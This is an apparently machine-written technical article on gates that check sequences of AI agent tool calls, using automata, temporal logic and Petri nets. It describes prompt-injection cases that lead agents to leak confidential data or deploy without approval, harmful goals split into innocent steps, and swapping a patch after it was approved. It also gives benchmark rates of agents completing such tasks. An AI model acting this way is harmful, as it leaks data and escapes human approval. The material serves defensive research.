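# Gating sequences of agent actions rather than single actions

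## How permitted actions add up to a forbidden outcome

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, such as a file reader, a web browser or an email account. The model picks a tool, receives the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. Each request to use a tool is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments (for an email, the recipient and the text). *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out that the model may reason at length between calls, but that reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls. The call is therefore a natural place for a check. A gate is software outside the agent that decides whether each proposed action goes ahead. A person can also do this job. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which many agents reach their tools, the model chooses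 when to call a tool, and the standard recommends that a person always be able to deny the call.

The simplest gate checks each action separately. Suppose a company's agent is allowed to read confidential files, write summaries, and email people outside the company, because it works with those files and with customers. If it reads a confidential file, summarises it, and emails the summary to an outside address, the gate approves all three steps because each is permitted, even though together they send confidential information outside the company.

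Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe nearly the same run, except that their agent first reads a vendor's document containing a planted instruction to send internal data out. They argue that nobody can classify the email from the tool call alone. The call is harmless if the email's text draws on a public document, but it is a leak if the text draws on the confidential one. Scanning the text for secrets helps a little, but a summary can leak a file without repeating any of its sentences.

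### Four ways the steps add up

Permitted actions can add up to a forbidden outcome when they happen in the wrong order. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) describe an agent that releases software by planning a patch, running tests and a security scan, obtaining human approval, and deploying. Deploying is the agent's job, so a list of forbidden actions won't include it. If an instruction hidden in a bug report causes the model to deploy immediately, the release goes live before anyone has approved it, even though the agent was allowed to take each action at some point.

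Permitted actions can also add up to a total that is too high. A customer-service agent that may refund up to $50 without asking can issue two hundred $50 refunds overnight, which costs the company $10,000 even though no single refund exceeds the limit. Gu and Zhu treat a budget as a stock of units that calls use up. When the stock is empty, the gate blocks the next call, however reasonable it looks.

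Reuse of a permission is less obvious, because it can happen without an attacker or a misbehaving model. In an example from *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a user confirms one transfer of $500. The system issues a single-use token and the money moves, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent reasonably asks again. If the system remembers only that the old token was used, it issues a new one, and a second $500 leaves the account on the strength of a single confirmation. Xu and colleagues ran models from three families through 10,152 trials with uncertain outcomes of this kind and found that the agents frequently repeated the call in an equivalent form.

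Their remedy ties the permitted number of uses to the action and the user's confirmation, and stores it in a durable record, so issuing a new token doesn't allow more uses. They also built an ordinary server-side ledger with the same records but a different token format. It protected equally well, which is good evidence that the protection comes from the records rather than the token design. However, the record can only limit how often the gate allows the transfer. It can't limit how often money moves after a crash unless the payment system can recognise retries.

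Finally, someone can split a harmful goal into harmless-looking tasks. Suppose an agent looks up a private person's employer, street, children's school and usual running route in turn. Each search is ordinary research, but together they produce a file for a stalker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case in which the operators divided an espionage campaign into small, innocent-looking tasks.

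Split goals are harder to gate than order, totals or reuse, which software can check or count using rules written in advance. With the stalker's file, it is unclear which lookup broke a rule, or what the rule was. Catching a split goal requires inferring a purpose from the whole run, which suits a monitor better than a counter, and the pieces may be spread across several runs.

Gu and Zhu discuss four of the usual defences. All four are worth having, but none of them tracks which actions have already happened and what those actions used up. A rule in the agent's instructions ("never deploy without approval") is text in the same context that an attacker can write into, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply. A classifier that screens messages checks whether the content looks malicious. Access control determines who may act, and a permission, once granted, usually stays valid for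 the next use. A sandbox limits the damage an action can do.

### How often agents go along with it

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, April 2026) measured how often agents complete harmful work of this kind when no gate blocks them. The benchmark has 2,653 tasks, each pairing a harmful objective with a series of steps that look legitimate one at a time. To build it, Feng and colleagues combined ten kinds of harm, including data theft, file destruction and exhaustion of computing resources, with ten ways of introducing or disguising the request. A language model filled in task templates for the combinations, producing more than 8,000 candidates. The researchers ran these in sandboxes and discarded those that failed to execute or made no sense. Two other models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, then checked that the intended harm was present, and people reviewed the remaining tasks.

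The tests covered three agent programs: Claude Code, which is Anthropic's coding agent, the open-source OpenClaw, and IFlow. Such programs supply the loop and the tools and can run on models from different developers. The results cover models from the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families and none of Anthropic's own, so the Claude Code figures describe that program with somebody else's model inside. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had done something harmful. For six models, Feng and colleagues give an overall rate in each of the three programs:

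| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

(Share of tasks in which the judge found harmful behaviour. The figure in the paper's abstract, 73.63%, belongs to Qwen3-Coder in Claude Code and is some way from the highest.)

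Kimi-K2 goes from 24.6% to 90.0% when only the surrounding program changes. Any safety training the model has had evidently does not carry over reliably between programs, which is a reason to want a check that does not depend on the model.

These rates are weaker evidence about accumulation than they look. One of the ten strategies states the harmful aim openly, and GLM-4.6 in Claude Code complied with it 92.8% of the time, more often than it did overall. The benchmark therefore partly measures how rarely models refuse. Some of the harm also appears without many steps. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the judge found harm after the first round in 23% to 34% of tasks, depending on the program. Later rounds still added a lot, raising the share from 23% after one round to 68% after three in IFlow, and from 34% to 45% in Claude Code.

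In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the same harmful tasks and varied only whether the agent saw each task whole or split. Six of the seven refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when whole but only 5.5% to 16.6% when split.

Feng and colleagues also gave the task descriptions to four guard models, which are classifiers that developers train to flag unsafe text. Shown only the first step of a task, no guard model flagged more than 5%. Shown all the steps together, the best of them, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged 27%, and the other three between 15% and 17%. Looking at steps singly misses nearly everything, then, but a longer view is not enough if the classifier does not know what to look for in it. (These classifiers read the requests and not the agent's actions, so the test says little about a gate that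 watches tool calls.)

### One decision at a time, with a memory

A gate on sequences must decide before each action runs, because by the end of the sequence the agent has already sent the email. Like the simplest gate, it checks one proposed action at a time, but its decision also depends on a state, which is the information about the run so far that it needs to evaluate the next action. For the confidential file, the state only needs to record whether the agent has read it.

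Supervisory control theory is the mathematics of such gates. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham first presented it in 1982 and published it in a journal in 1987. According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), engineers could already simulate factories, traffic and databases but had no general method for deriving a controller from a model of such a system and a statement of what it must not do.

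*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) defines the basic terms. An event is one occurrence that the formal model represents separately, such as a tool call, a tool's result or a human approval. Here *r* stands for reading the confidential file, *s* for summarising and *e* for emailing an outside address. A trace is the ordered list of events so far, without clock times, so the leak is the trace *rse*. A prefix of a trace is any beginning of it. The prefixes of *rse* are the empty trace, in which nothing has happened yet, *r*, *rs* and *rse* itself.

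A language here is a set of traces, and the theory uses two. The plant, a term from control engineering, models everything the agent and its surroundings could do without a gate. In this example, it contains every trace made of *r*, *s* and *e*, in any order and of any length. The specification is the set of allowed traces, here those in which no *e* comes after an *r*. The trace *ers* is allowed and *rse* is not, although they contain the same three events.

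That pair shows why a gate without memory must fail here. Such a gate can only sort events into permitted and refused. If *A* is the permitted set, the gate allows every trace built from members of *A*, and no choice of *A* gives the specification. If *A* contains both *r* and *e*, the gate allows the leak. A gate that refuses *e* or *r* is safe, but it blocks work the company wanted done, because without *e* the agent can never write to a customer and without *r* it can never open the file.

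A supervisor escapes the dilemma because it is a function from traces to sets of events. For each trace *w* that the plant can produce, it gives the set *f*(*w*) of events permitted next:

- *f*(empty trace) = {*r*, *s*, *e*}
- *f*(*r*) = *f*(*rs*) = {*r*, *s*}

The set of permitted events must always include those that no gate can refuse, such as a tool returning an error. Wonham and colleagues chose the word "supervisor" to contrast with "controller", which conventionally means something that forces actions. A supervisor only rules events out, and the agent picks from what is left.

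In practice, a gate can use a finite automaton instead of storing whole traces and looking them up. The automaton has a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and event. The file example needs two states, "not yet read" and "read". The event *r* moves the automaton from "not yet read" to "read", and *s* leaves the state unchanged. The gate allows an outside email in "not yet read", which also leaves the state unchanged, and refuses it in "read". The gate treats all traces that end in the same state alike, so it needs to store only the current state.

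A supervisor can need far fewer states than the system it controls. In Ramadge and Wonham's example, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms, and the supervisor can shut every door except one. It must keep the animals apart and always leave them a way back to their starting rooms. The animals can occupy 25 combinations of rooms, but the supervisor that meets these requirements while allowing the most freedom needs only two states.

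Counting rules also fit this scheme. Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a store of parts from which a machine may never take more than others have put in. Gu and Zhu's rule that deployments never exceed approvals has the same form. The rule must hold at every prefix of the sequence. "Deploy, approve" ends with equal counts, but its prefix "deploy" already breaks the rule, and a later approval does not undo the release. However, a finite automaton can enforce such a rule only up to a number of unused approvals fixed in advance, because each possible count needs its own state. Gu and Zhu instead use a Petri net, which records each unused approval as a mark in a container called a place.

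The gate has to keep this state somewhere, and the tool call does not include it. The July 2026 release of the tool standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), removed the session that used to link requests, so each call is now separate and any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs continuity can issue a reference and have the model pass it back with later calls. That may work for a shopping basket, but a gate would do better to keep its own record, because the model is the component it checks.

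The two-state gate records only whether the agent has opened the confidential file. Once it has, the gate refuses every outside email for the rest of the run, including one that confirms a lunch booking. Palumbo and colleagues avoid this by recording which earlier messages and results may have influenced each new action. Their example rule refuses an outside email only if it depends on both sensitive data and untrusted input. The agent can then send the lunch confirmation, provided the record of influences is accurate enough to distinguish it from the summary.

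## Writing a limit on sequences

The two-state automaton for the confidential file fits in a small table, which a gate can follow directly. As before, *r* stands for reading the file, *s* for summarising and *e* for emailing an outside address:

| Current state | *r* | *s* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| not yet read (start) | go to "read" | stay | stay |
| read | stay | stay | refuse |

On the trace *ers*, the gate stays in "not yet read" when the agent sends the email, moves to "read" when the agent opens the file, and stays there during the summary. It never reaches the "refuse" entry, so the agent completes all three steps. On *rse*, the gate moves to "read" when the agent opens the file and stays there during the summary. Trying to send the email then leads to the "refuse" entry, so the gate blocks the email.

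In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) drew nearly the same automaton for programs that might read files and then send messages, but labeled each move with a condition instead of a single event. In the state "read", the only move is labeled "not Send", which covers every action other than sending. For an agent with two hundred tools, this saves the rule's author from filling in two hundred columns. The risk is that a tool added later, such as one for posting on a public web page, counts as "not Send" until someone classifies it as sending.

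The rule is also stricter than its purpose requires, since it stops even emails that have nothing to do with the file. Schneider explains why a monitor that watches one run cannot enforce exactly "no information leaks". Whether information flowed from a file into a message depends partly on what the message would have been if the file had been different, and one run does not show that. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that excludes leaks.

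Schneider's monitors terminate a program that is about to break the rule. A gate for an agent can instead refuse a single call and let the agent continue, provided the gate's state is still correct afterwards. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses the call and computes the state that would follow. If that state breaks a rule, the monitor discards it along with the call, so the record covers only what actually happened.

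An automaton can also expose a fault before the agent runs. Some developers build an agent as an explicit graph of steps, with arrows showing which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) pairs every step of such a graph with every state of the automaton and searches for a path that leads to a violation. The search takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps. The search is less useful for an agent that chooses freely among its tools, because such an agent can call them in almost any order, so the search will nearly always find a violation.

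### Formulas about the past

Automata become hard to read when a rule combines several conditions, because the table needs a row for each combination. Past-time temporal logic is more compact. It adds a few operators about earlier events to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, used it at NASA to check running programs. After a trace of *n* events, three of their operators have these meanings:

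- "once *F*" is true if *F* was true at some event from the first to the *n*th.
- "*F* since *G*" is true if *G* was true at some event, and *F* has been true at every event after that one, up to and including the *n*th.
- "previously *F*" is true if *F* was true at event *n* − 1.

The rule about the file is then a single line, which must be true at every event:

*e* → not once *r*

The arrow means "if … then". On *ers*, the formula is true at every event, because no *r* has occurred when the email goes out and the other two events are not emails. On *rse*, it is false at the third event.

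Rules about order look much the same. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) writes "*a* before *b*" as *b* → once *a*. If *a* is a human approval and *b* is executing the approved action, this rule stops any execution before the first approval. However, "once *a*" stays true from then on, so one approval covers every later execution.

To require an approval that nobody has used yet, the formula needs "since". The condition "not *x* since *a*" is true when an approval has occurred and no execution has followed it. The rule is

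*x* → previously (not *x* since *a*)

The word "previously" is necessary because an execution uses up the approval. At the event *x*, "not *x*" is false, so without "previously" the rule would forbid every execution. The first event has no previous event. Havelund and Roşu assume that conditions before monitoring began were the same as at the first event, because a monitor may start in the middle of a run. Other versions of the logic treat "previously" as false at that point. The choice doesn't matter here, because the rule forbids an execution that comes first under either version.

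Havelund and Roşu also define a weak "since", which is also true if *F* has been true from the beginning, even if *G* has never happened. With the weak version, "not *x* since *a*" is true at the start of a run, before anyone has approved or executed anything. If the agent first reads a file and then proposes an execution, the rule allows the execution without any approval. The two versions differ by one letter in the notation, and a test run that starts with an approval would not reveal that someone had used the weak version by mistake.

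To check such a formula, the gate does not need to keep the trace. The value of each operator depends only on the current event and the operator's value one event earlier:

- once *r*, now = *r* now, or (once *r*, before)
- (not *x* since *a*), now = *a* now, or (not *x* now, and the same condition before)

The file rule and the approval rule therefore each need one stored yes-or-no value. The next table shows the approval rule over seven events. "Unused approval" is the stored value of "not *x* since *a*".

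| Event | Unused approval before? | Gate's decision | Unused approval after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| approval | no | record it | yes |
| execution | yes | allow | no |
| execution | no | refuse | no |
| approval | no | record it | yes |
| approval | yes | record it | yes |
| execution | yes | allow | no |
| execution | no | refuse | no |

Havelund and Roşu's algorithm does this for any formula of the logic. It lists the formula's parts, from the whole formula down to the single conditions, and keeps two bits for each part: its value at the last event and its value now. At each event it computes the new values from the smallest parts upwards, then copies them over the old ones. Their worked example has nine parts, so it needs eighteen bits, however long the program runs. The time per event grows only with the length of the formula. Their program reports a violation after the event, while a gate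 does the same calculation on the proposed event and allows it only if the formula remains true.

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, uses "since" to write a rule for a group of coding agents. One agent tests a patch, another checks it for security problems, and a third merges it into the main code. The third agent may merge the patch only if the tests passed and no failure or new round of testing has followed, and if a similar condition holds for the security check. Both results must also be for the version it is about to merge. Otherwise, someone could change the patch after it passed and merge the new version based on the old result.

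### What formulas and automata can express

Checking a formula about the past requires storing a fixed number of bits, which have a finite number of combinations. Treating each combination as a state gives a finite automaton, so a finite automaton can express anything these formulas can.

Not every automaton can be written as a formula. Suppose one button both freezes and unfreezes software releases, and no release may happen during a freeze. A two-state automaton can enforce this rule by changing state at every press. A formula would have to distinguish an odd number of presses from an even number, which these operators cannot do when the presses are the only information about whether a freeze is on. In practice, the system can report "frozen" or "not frozen" separately, which makes the formula trivial.

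Everyday rules may not need much more than this. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 rules about the order of events in agent workflows, and all 15 could be written in a language with seven sentence forms, each of which translates into a finite automaton. They also designed the language, so this is only mild evidence about which rules other people will want to write.

A more general reason to write a gate's rules about the past is that such rules can express every safety property. A safety property is a rule whose violations can each be detected at a definite point in the trace and cannot be undone afterward. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* proves that the safety properties are exactly the rules of the form "at every point, the trace so far satisfies *P*". Here *P* can be any condition on a finite trace. The operators above can express only some of these conditions, and for agents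 the most important omission is counting.

### Why counting needs something else

In the seven-event table, the gate refused the last execution although people had given three approvals and the agent had executed only two actions. The stored value can only be yes or no, so two approvals in a row have the same effect as one. That is correct if the second was an accidental double click, but wrong if a person approved two separate actions.

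Under the counting rule, the number of executions can't exceed the number of approvals at any point in the trace. No finite automaton can express this rule if the number of unused approvals has no limit.

Suppose an automaton with *k* states enforced the rule exactly. Consider the *k* + 1 traces that consist of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to *k* approvals. At least two of them must leave the automaton in the same state, say those with *m* and *n* approvals, where *m* is smaller than *n*. If the agent then proposes *n* executions in a row, the rule allows all of them after *n* approvals but not after *m*. Because the automaton is in the same state in both cases, it must make the same decisions, so it either refuses an approved execution or allows an unapproved one.

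An automaton with three states, for instance, cannot distinguish all four of the cases "none", "one", "two" and "three". If it cannot distinguish two approvals from three, it will either allow a third execution after two approvals or refuse a third execution after three. A set of traces is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those traces, and Gu and Zhu give essentially this proof that the counting rule is not regular. Every formula of the past-time logic translates into a finite automaton, so no such formula can express the rule either.

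A computer can still count easily. Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states, and Schneider also writes them as short programs with variables. The counting rule then needs one whole-number variable. The gate adds one at each approval, subtracts one at each execution, and refuses an execution when the number is zero. Ramadge and Wonham's general theory also allows infinitely many states so that it can include counters. An unlimited counter is difficult to analyze, though, because many methods for proving that a gate is safe list all of its states, and the counter has infinitely many.

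### Petri nets and the monitor place

A Petri net can represent the count without a separate state for each number. It consists of places, which hold marks, and transitions, which stand for actions. (Marks are usually called "tokens", but Gu and Zhu avoid that word because it also refers to the units of text that language models process.) An arrow from a place to a transition gives the number of marks the action removes from that place, and an arrow from a transition to a place gives the number it adds to that place. An action can happen only if every place it removes marks from holds enough of them.

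For the approval rule, one place *p* is enough. Each approval adds a mark to it and each execution removes one. Let *M*₀(*p*) be the number of marks at the start and *M*(*p*) the number now. Then

*M*(*p*) = *M*₀(*p*) + approvals − executions

A place cannot hold fewer than zero marks, because an execution cannot remove a mark that is not there. Therefore

*M*₀(*p*) + approvals − executions ≥ 0

and if the place starts empty, executions never exceed approvals. The equation is true after every event, so the inequality is true at every prefix of the trace, as the rule requires. On the seven events in the table, the place holds one mark, then none, and the gate refuses the third event. The next two approvals bring it to two marks, and both of the remaining executions go ahead.

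Gu and Zhu call *p* a monitor place, a term from earlier work on Petri nets. The proof does not require checking the net's possible states, so it holds for any number of approvals. They do need to limit the number when they compute a supervisor that must also allow for events it cannot refuse, because that computation goes through the states one by one.

The same construction enforces any limit on a weighted total. Suppose an agent may spend 100 units, an ordinary tool call costs 1 and a web search costs 5. The limit is

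calls + 5 × searches ≤ 100

The monitor place starts with 100 marks. Each call removes one and each search removes five, so the marks left are always 100 minus the amount spent. In general, an action with a positive weight removes that many marks, and one with a negative weight adds them. In the approval rule, an execution has weight 1, an approval has weight −1 and the limit is 0.

If the gate sees every event and can refuse every action that removes marks, a monitor place blocks only actions that would break the limit. It does not check whether the agent can still finish. For example, an agent that has used 98 units gets stuck if it needs one more search and that search would exceed the limit, even though it has broken no rule.

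Totals also can't express some rules about order. The traces *ers* and *rse* each contain one email, one summary and one read, so an inequality on totals is either true of both complete traces or false of both. But the file rule allows the first and forbids the second. A Petri net can express this rule with two places and one mark. The mark starts in a place called "unopened", and the first read moves it to "opened". An outside email takes the mark from "unopened" and puts it back, so the agent can send any number of outside emails before the first read and none afterwards. Later reads do the same with "opened". Any finite automaton can be written as a Petri net in this way, with one place for each state and one mark that shows the current state.

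### Permissions that an action uses up

The email in that net tests a condition without using it up. Gu and Zhu distinguish a tested condition, whose mark the action returns, from a spent one, whose mark the action removes for good. One approval allows any number of executions if they only test for it, but each execution needs a new approval if it spends the old one. The two formulas given earlier differ in much the same way, since "once *a*" tests for an approval and "not *x* since *a*" treats it as spent after one execution.

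Ordinary software often only checks a permission that it should also use up. A database field that reads "approved = yes" still reads that way the second time an agent checks it, so a replayed request gets through. Some conditions, however, should only be checked. In Gu and Zhu's model of an agent that releases software, starting a release uses up the human approval and the scheduled release slot, but only checks that no freeze is in force, because a release leaves that condition unchanged.

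If each approval covers only one action, somebody has to keep giving new ones. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that several tool calls may carry out a single decision by the user, and suggests reusing an approval while its conditions are still valid. Booking a trip may take a dozen calls, and a person who has to confirm each one will soon stop reading the requests. A Petri net can allow a limited number of uses by having one approval add several marks. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement with permissions for one, two, five and ten uses. In 7,896 trials, their system never allowed more uses than the user had confirmed, and the permitted uses went through.

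The count is reliable only if the rule for adding marks is sound. As with the $500 transfer, a repeated request must not produce a new mark without a new human decision. Repeated requests are common. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with uncertain outcomes, the agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs, and in 58% of the runs where the acknowledgement was lost.

An approval must also apply only to what the person approved. Suppose someone approves a harmless patch, and the agent then deploys a different one. A plain monitor place allows this because the number of deployments does not exceed the number of approvals. Gu and Zhu prevent it by giving each mark a colour, which is data that the mark carries. Here the colour is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically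 impossible if the hash function is sound.

When a person approves a patch, the net adds a mark with that patch's hash. When the agent proposes a deployment, the gate calculates the hash of the file to be deployed and looks for a matching mark. If the patch has been substituted, there is no matching mark and the gate blocks the deployment. In effect, the net has a separate approval place for every hash, and the counting inequality applies to each separately, so two approvals of patch A allow two deployments of patch A and none of patch B.

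The gate has to calculate the hash itself, from the file that will run. If the agent supplies the hash, or if it is calculated from a description of the action, a different file could be swapped in. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that approvals had to match the exact bytes about to run and expire after one use, because in testing, attacks got through earlier versions without these checks.

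Exact matching works better for files than for requests. Two payment requests can have the same effect but different hashes because one writes the amount as "500" and the other as "500.00". A system that limits repeated payments must recognise them as the same action. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool that convert equivalent requests to a standard form. This reduced the share of equivalent requests that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%, and in their tests the rules never treated two requests with different effects as the same.

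### Knowing which sequences to forbid

All three notations start from a rule that somebody already has in mind. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing a human reviewer what the pending action would bring about, given the steps before it. In a user study, reviewers with this display approved fewer unsafe actions than reviewers with an ordinary log of the same evidence, although the sample was too small to show how large the difference is. This approach still requires the user to say what is forbidden. Software such as *MENTOR* (2026) can help with the wording by using language models to turn written policies into temporal formulas, but any harm the policy leaves out will also be missing from the formulas unless someone adds it.

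Gu and Zhu give examples of what goes wrong when the model is incomplete or mistaken. If nobody lists a credential leak among the forbidden outcomes, a gate can follow all its rules and still allow one. If the net starts with an approval that no person gave, the first execution needs no human decision. And if the software that translates tool calls into events labels the deletion of a live database as that of a test copy, the gate applies the wrong rule. Gu and Zhu consider this translation the part most prone to error in practice.

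Xu and colleagues measured how much such labels matter. With correct labels, their system allowed no unsafe actions in 9,584 test cases. When they mislabelled tools that change things as read-only, it allowed 9,302 unsafe actions. The counting still worked, but the check that should have come first no longer treated the actions as risky.

A good rule is hard to find for some harms, such as the stalker's file compiled from ordinary searches. A monitor place with two marks for each person could limit the agent to two of the four searches, but someone would first have to think of that combination and the many others that would serve a stalker equally well. The rule would also stop a parent planning a move who wants the agent to look up a new employer, a street, a school and a place to go running.

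## Refusing or altering an action, and what the agent does next

Some rules are clear and worth having, but no gate can enforce them by refusing actions. For example, an agent can break the rule "every customer who places an order is eventually notified" by never writing to the customer, which leaves the gate no action to refuse.

### What halting a run can enforce

Schneider worked out the limits of a monitor that watches one run and can only halt it. The monitor has access to the steps so far and the step about to happen, but it has no model of the program, so it cannot determine what the program will do later or what it would have done with different inputs. Any rule the monitor enforces exactly must therefore meet three conditions.

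The rule must judge each run on its own, because the monitor never sees a second run to compare. An exact ban on information leaks fails this condition, because it can only be judged by comparing runs.

A violation must also be final, meaning that no later action can turn the forbidden trace into an allowed one. Suppose a rule forbids the trace "order" but allows "order, notify". Before the program places the order, the monitor cannot determine whether the notice will follow, and the program might crash in between. Halting the program before the order is the only sure way to prevent the forbidden trace, but it also prevents the allowed one.

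Finally, every forbidden run must break the rule after a finite number of steps, because a monitor halts a program at some particular step. If an endless run breaks the rule but none of its prefixes does, the monitor never reaches a step at which it should act.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. The ban on outside emails after reading the confidential file is one. The trace *rse* violates it at the third event, regardless of other runs or later events. The notification rule is not a safety property. If an order without a notice counts as a violation immediately, a later notice repairs it, so the violation is not final. If it doesn't count yet, only a run that continues forever without a notice breaks the rule, and that can't be detected after any finite number of steps.

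The notification rule is a liveness property, which means that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. Roughly, a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and a gate cannot make that happen by halting a run. A gate that refuses every action satisfies every safety property that an idle agent would, but customers are never notified.

A deadline turns the notification rule into a safety property, since the rule is irreversibly broken once an hour passes without a notice. The monitor still cannot enforce it because, as Schneider points out, time keeps passing after a program is halted. A gate could enforce a limit counted in steps, such as "notify the customer within twenty tool calls of the order", because a halted program takes no more steps. If the notice had not been sent by the twentieth call, the gate would refuse any other call. But if the agent then gave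 up, the customer would never be notified, even though the agent had complied with the rule.

A supervisor's advantage over these monitors is the plant, its model of what could happen next. This model allows it to be nonblocking, meaning that it always leaves some way to finish the task. For example, if a search through the plant's states has identified deleting the customer's email address before sending the notice as a dead end, the supervisor could refuse the deletion. The agent can then still send the notice, but the refusal doesn't ensure that it will.

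### Holding back, replacing and inserting actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action without ending the program and can insert actions of its own. It can also delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives an example of a rule that delay makes enforceable: every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The automaton holds each payment back until the confirmation arrives:

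| Program attempts | Automaton executes | Still held back |
|---|---|---|
| pay | nothing | pay |
| confirm | pay, confirm | nothing |
| pay | nothing | pay |

If the program stops here, the second payment never happens, and the executed trace "pay, confirm" obeys the rule. If another confirmation arrives, the automaton executes the payment and the confirmation in their original order. The automaton therefore never executes a violation and never changes a run that would have obeyed the rule.

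This is a renewal property, meaning that an endless run satisfies the rule exactly when the trace so far satisfies it at infinitely many points. Here, those are the points at which no payment is waiting for a confirmation. The automaton holds actions back until the next such point and then releases them. Delay doesn't help with every rule, though. Every finite trace satisfies "the agent eventually stops opening new support tickets", so the automaton never holds anything back, even if the agent opens tickets forever.

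Inserting actions is a practical way to handle the notification problem. If the agent marks the task finished without writing to the customer, the software around it can send a standard notice. This works when the notice needs no judgment, but it is less useful when the agent was supposed to explain why an order was late.

Delay is harder to use with agents. Ligatti and Reddy observe that edit automata assume a program that never waits for the result of an action. Even a program that reads an input and then prints it breaks this assumption, because it has nothing to print until the read has happened. A language-model agent breaks it at almost every step, since it usually reads a tool's result before choosing the next call. If a gate holds back a payment until the agent confirms it, and the agent confirms only after seeing the receipt, neither the payment nor the confirmation happens.

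If the gate returned an invented receipt, the agent would make plans, and perhaps promises to the customer, based on a payment that doesn't exist. An honest reply such as "payment queued" avoids this, but works only if the agent can sensibly continue without knowing whether the payment will succeed.

Ligatti and Reddy propose a more realistic model, the mandatory results automaton, which must answer each action before it receives the next one. It can change both the action and the result. In one of their examples, a program asks for a list of files, and the monitor removes the hidden files before returning the list. In another, a program tries to shut down the computer, and the monitor first asks the user to confirm. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that monitors of this type can enforce all safety properties and some liveness properties. They have this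 extra power partly because the rules can cover the monitor's own behavior. For example, a monitor can guarantee that it will pass on every request for a list of files, but that doesn't enable it to make an agent notify a customer.

For gates on agents, Ray proves a result close to Schneider's. The gate must decide before each irreversible action, and it must not interfere with any run that follows the rule. Such a gate can enforce exactly the safety properties that its memory can track. It cannot enforce the payment rule, because it cannot take back a payment, and refusing the payment would also stop an agent that was about to confirm it. Letting the gate substitute a different action does not make any more rules enforceable, but it can save useful work, for example by removing one outside recipient from an email instead of refusing the whole email.

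### The cost of trying again

In classical supervisory control, a disabled event does not occur. The mouse in Ramadge and Wonham's maze finds a door shut, and the theory does not describe how the mouse responds. A language-model agent receives the refusal as an error message in the text it reads before its next proposal. It may then try something else, repeat the same call, or give up.

Gu and Zhu compare safe supervisors by their intrusiveness, which is the expected number of inference calls until the task ends. An inference call is one run of the language model. Each new proposal requires one, which takes time and money. Supervisory control usually aims for the maximally permissive supervisor, which refuses nothing that some safe supervisor could allow. A small example shows that this supervisor can be far from the least intrusive.

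Suppose an agent has to answer a customer's question. It can answer directly from the company's database, or it can first open a web page. Opening the page is harmless in itself, but the page contains a planted instruction to email customer data to an outsider. The gate always refuses that email. The agent's behaviour depends on two probabilities:

- At the start, it proposes opening the page with probability *a* and answering directly with probability 1 − *a*.
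- After opening the page, it proposes the forbidden email with probability *b* and answering the question with probability 1 − *b*.

The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent open the page, because the gate can still prevent the email afterwards. Let *R* be the expected number of calls from that point until the agent answers. The agent makes one call, and with probability *b* the gate refuses it and the agent is back where it was. So *R* = 1 + *bR*, which gives *R* = 1/(1 − *b*). Adding the first call, the expected total is

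1 + *a*/(1 − *b*)

A stricter supervisor refuses to open the page. The agent then stays at the start until it proposes answering directly, which takes

1/(1 − *a*)

calls on average. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99, the maximally permissive supervisor costs 1 + 0.5/0.01 = 51 calls and the stricter one costs 1/0.5 = 2. Both are safe, and both let the agent finish.

The stricter supervisor is cheaper whenever *b* is greater than *a*. With *a* fixed at 0.5, the comparison changes as follows:

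| *b* | Maximally permissive | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 calls | 2 calls |
| 0.5 | 2 calls | 2 calls |
| 0.9 | 6 calls | 2 calls |
| 0.99 | 51 calls | 2 calls |

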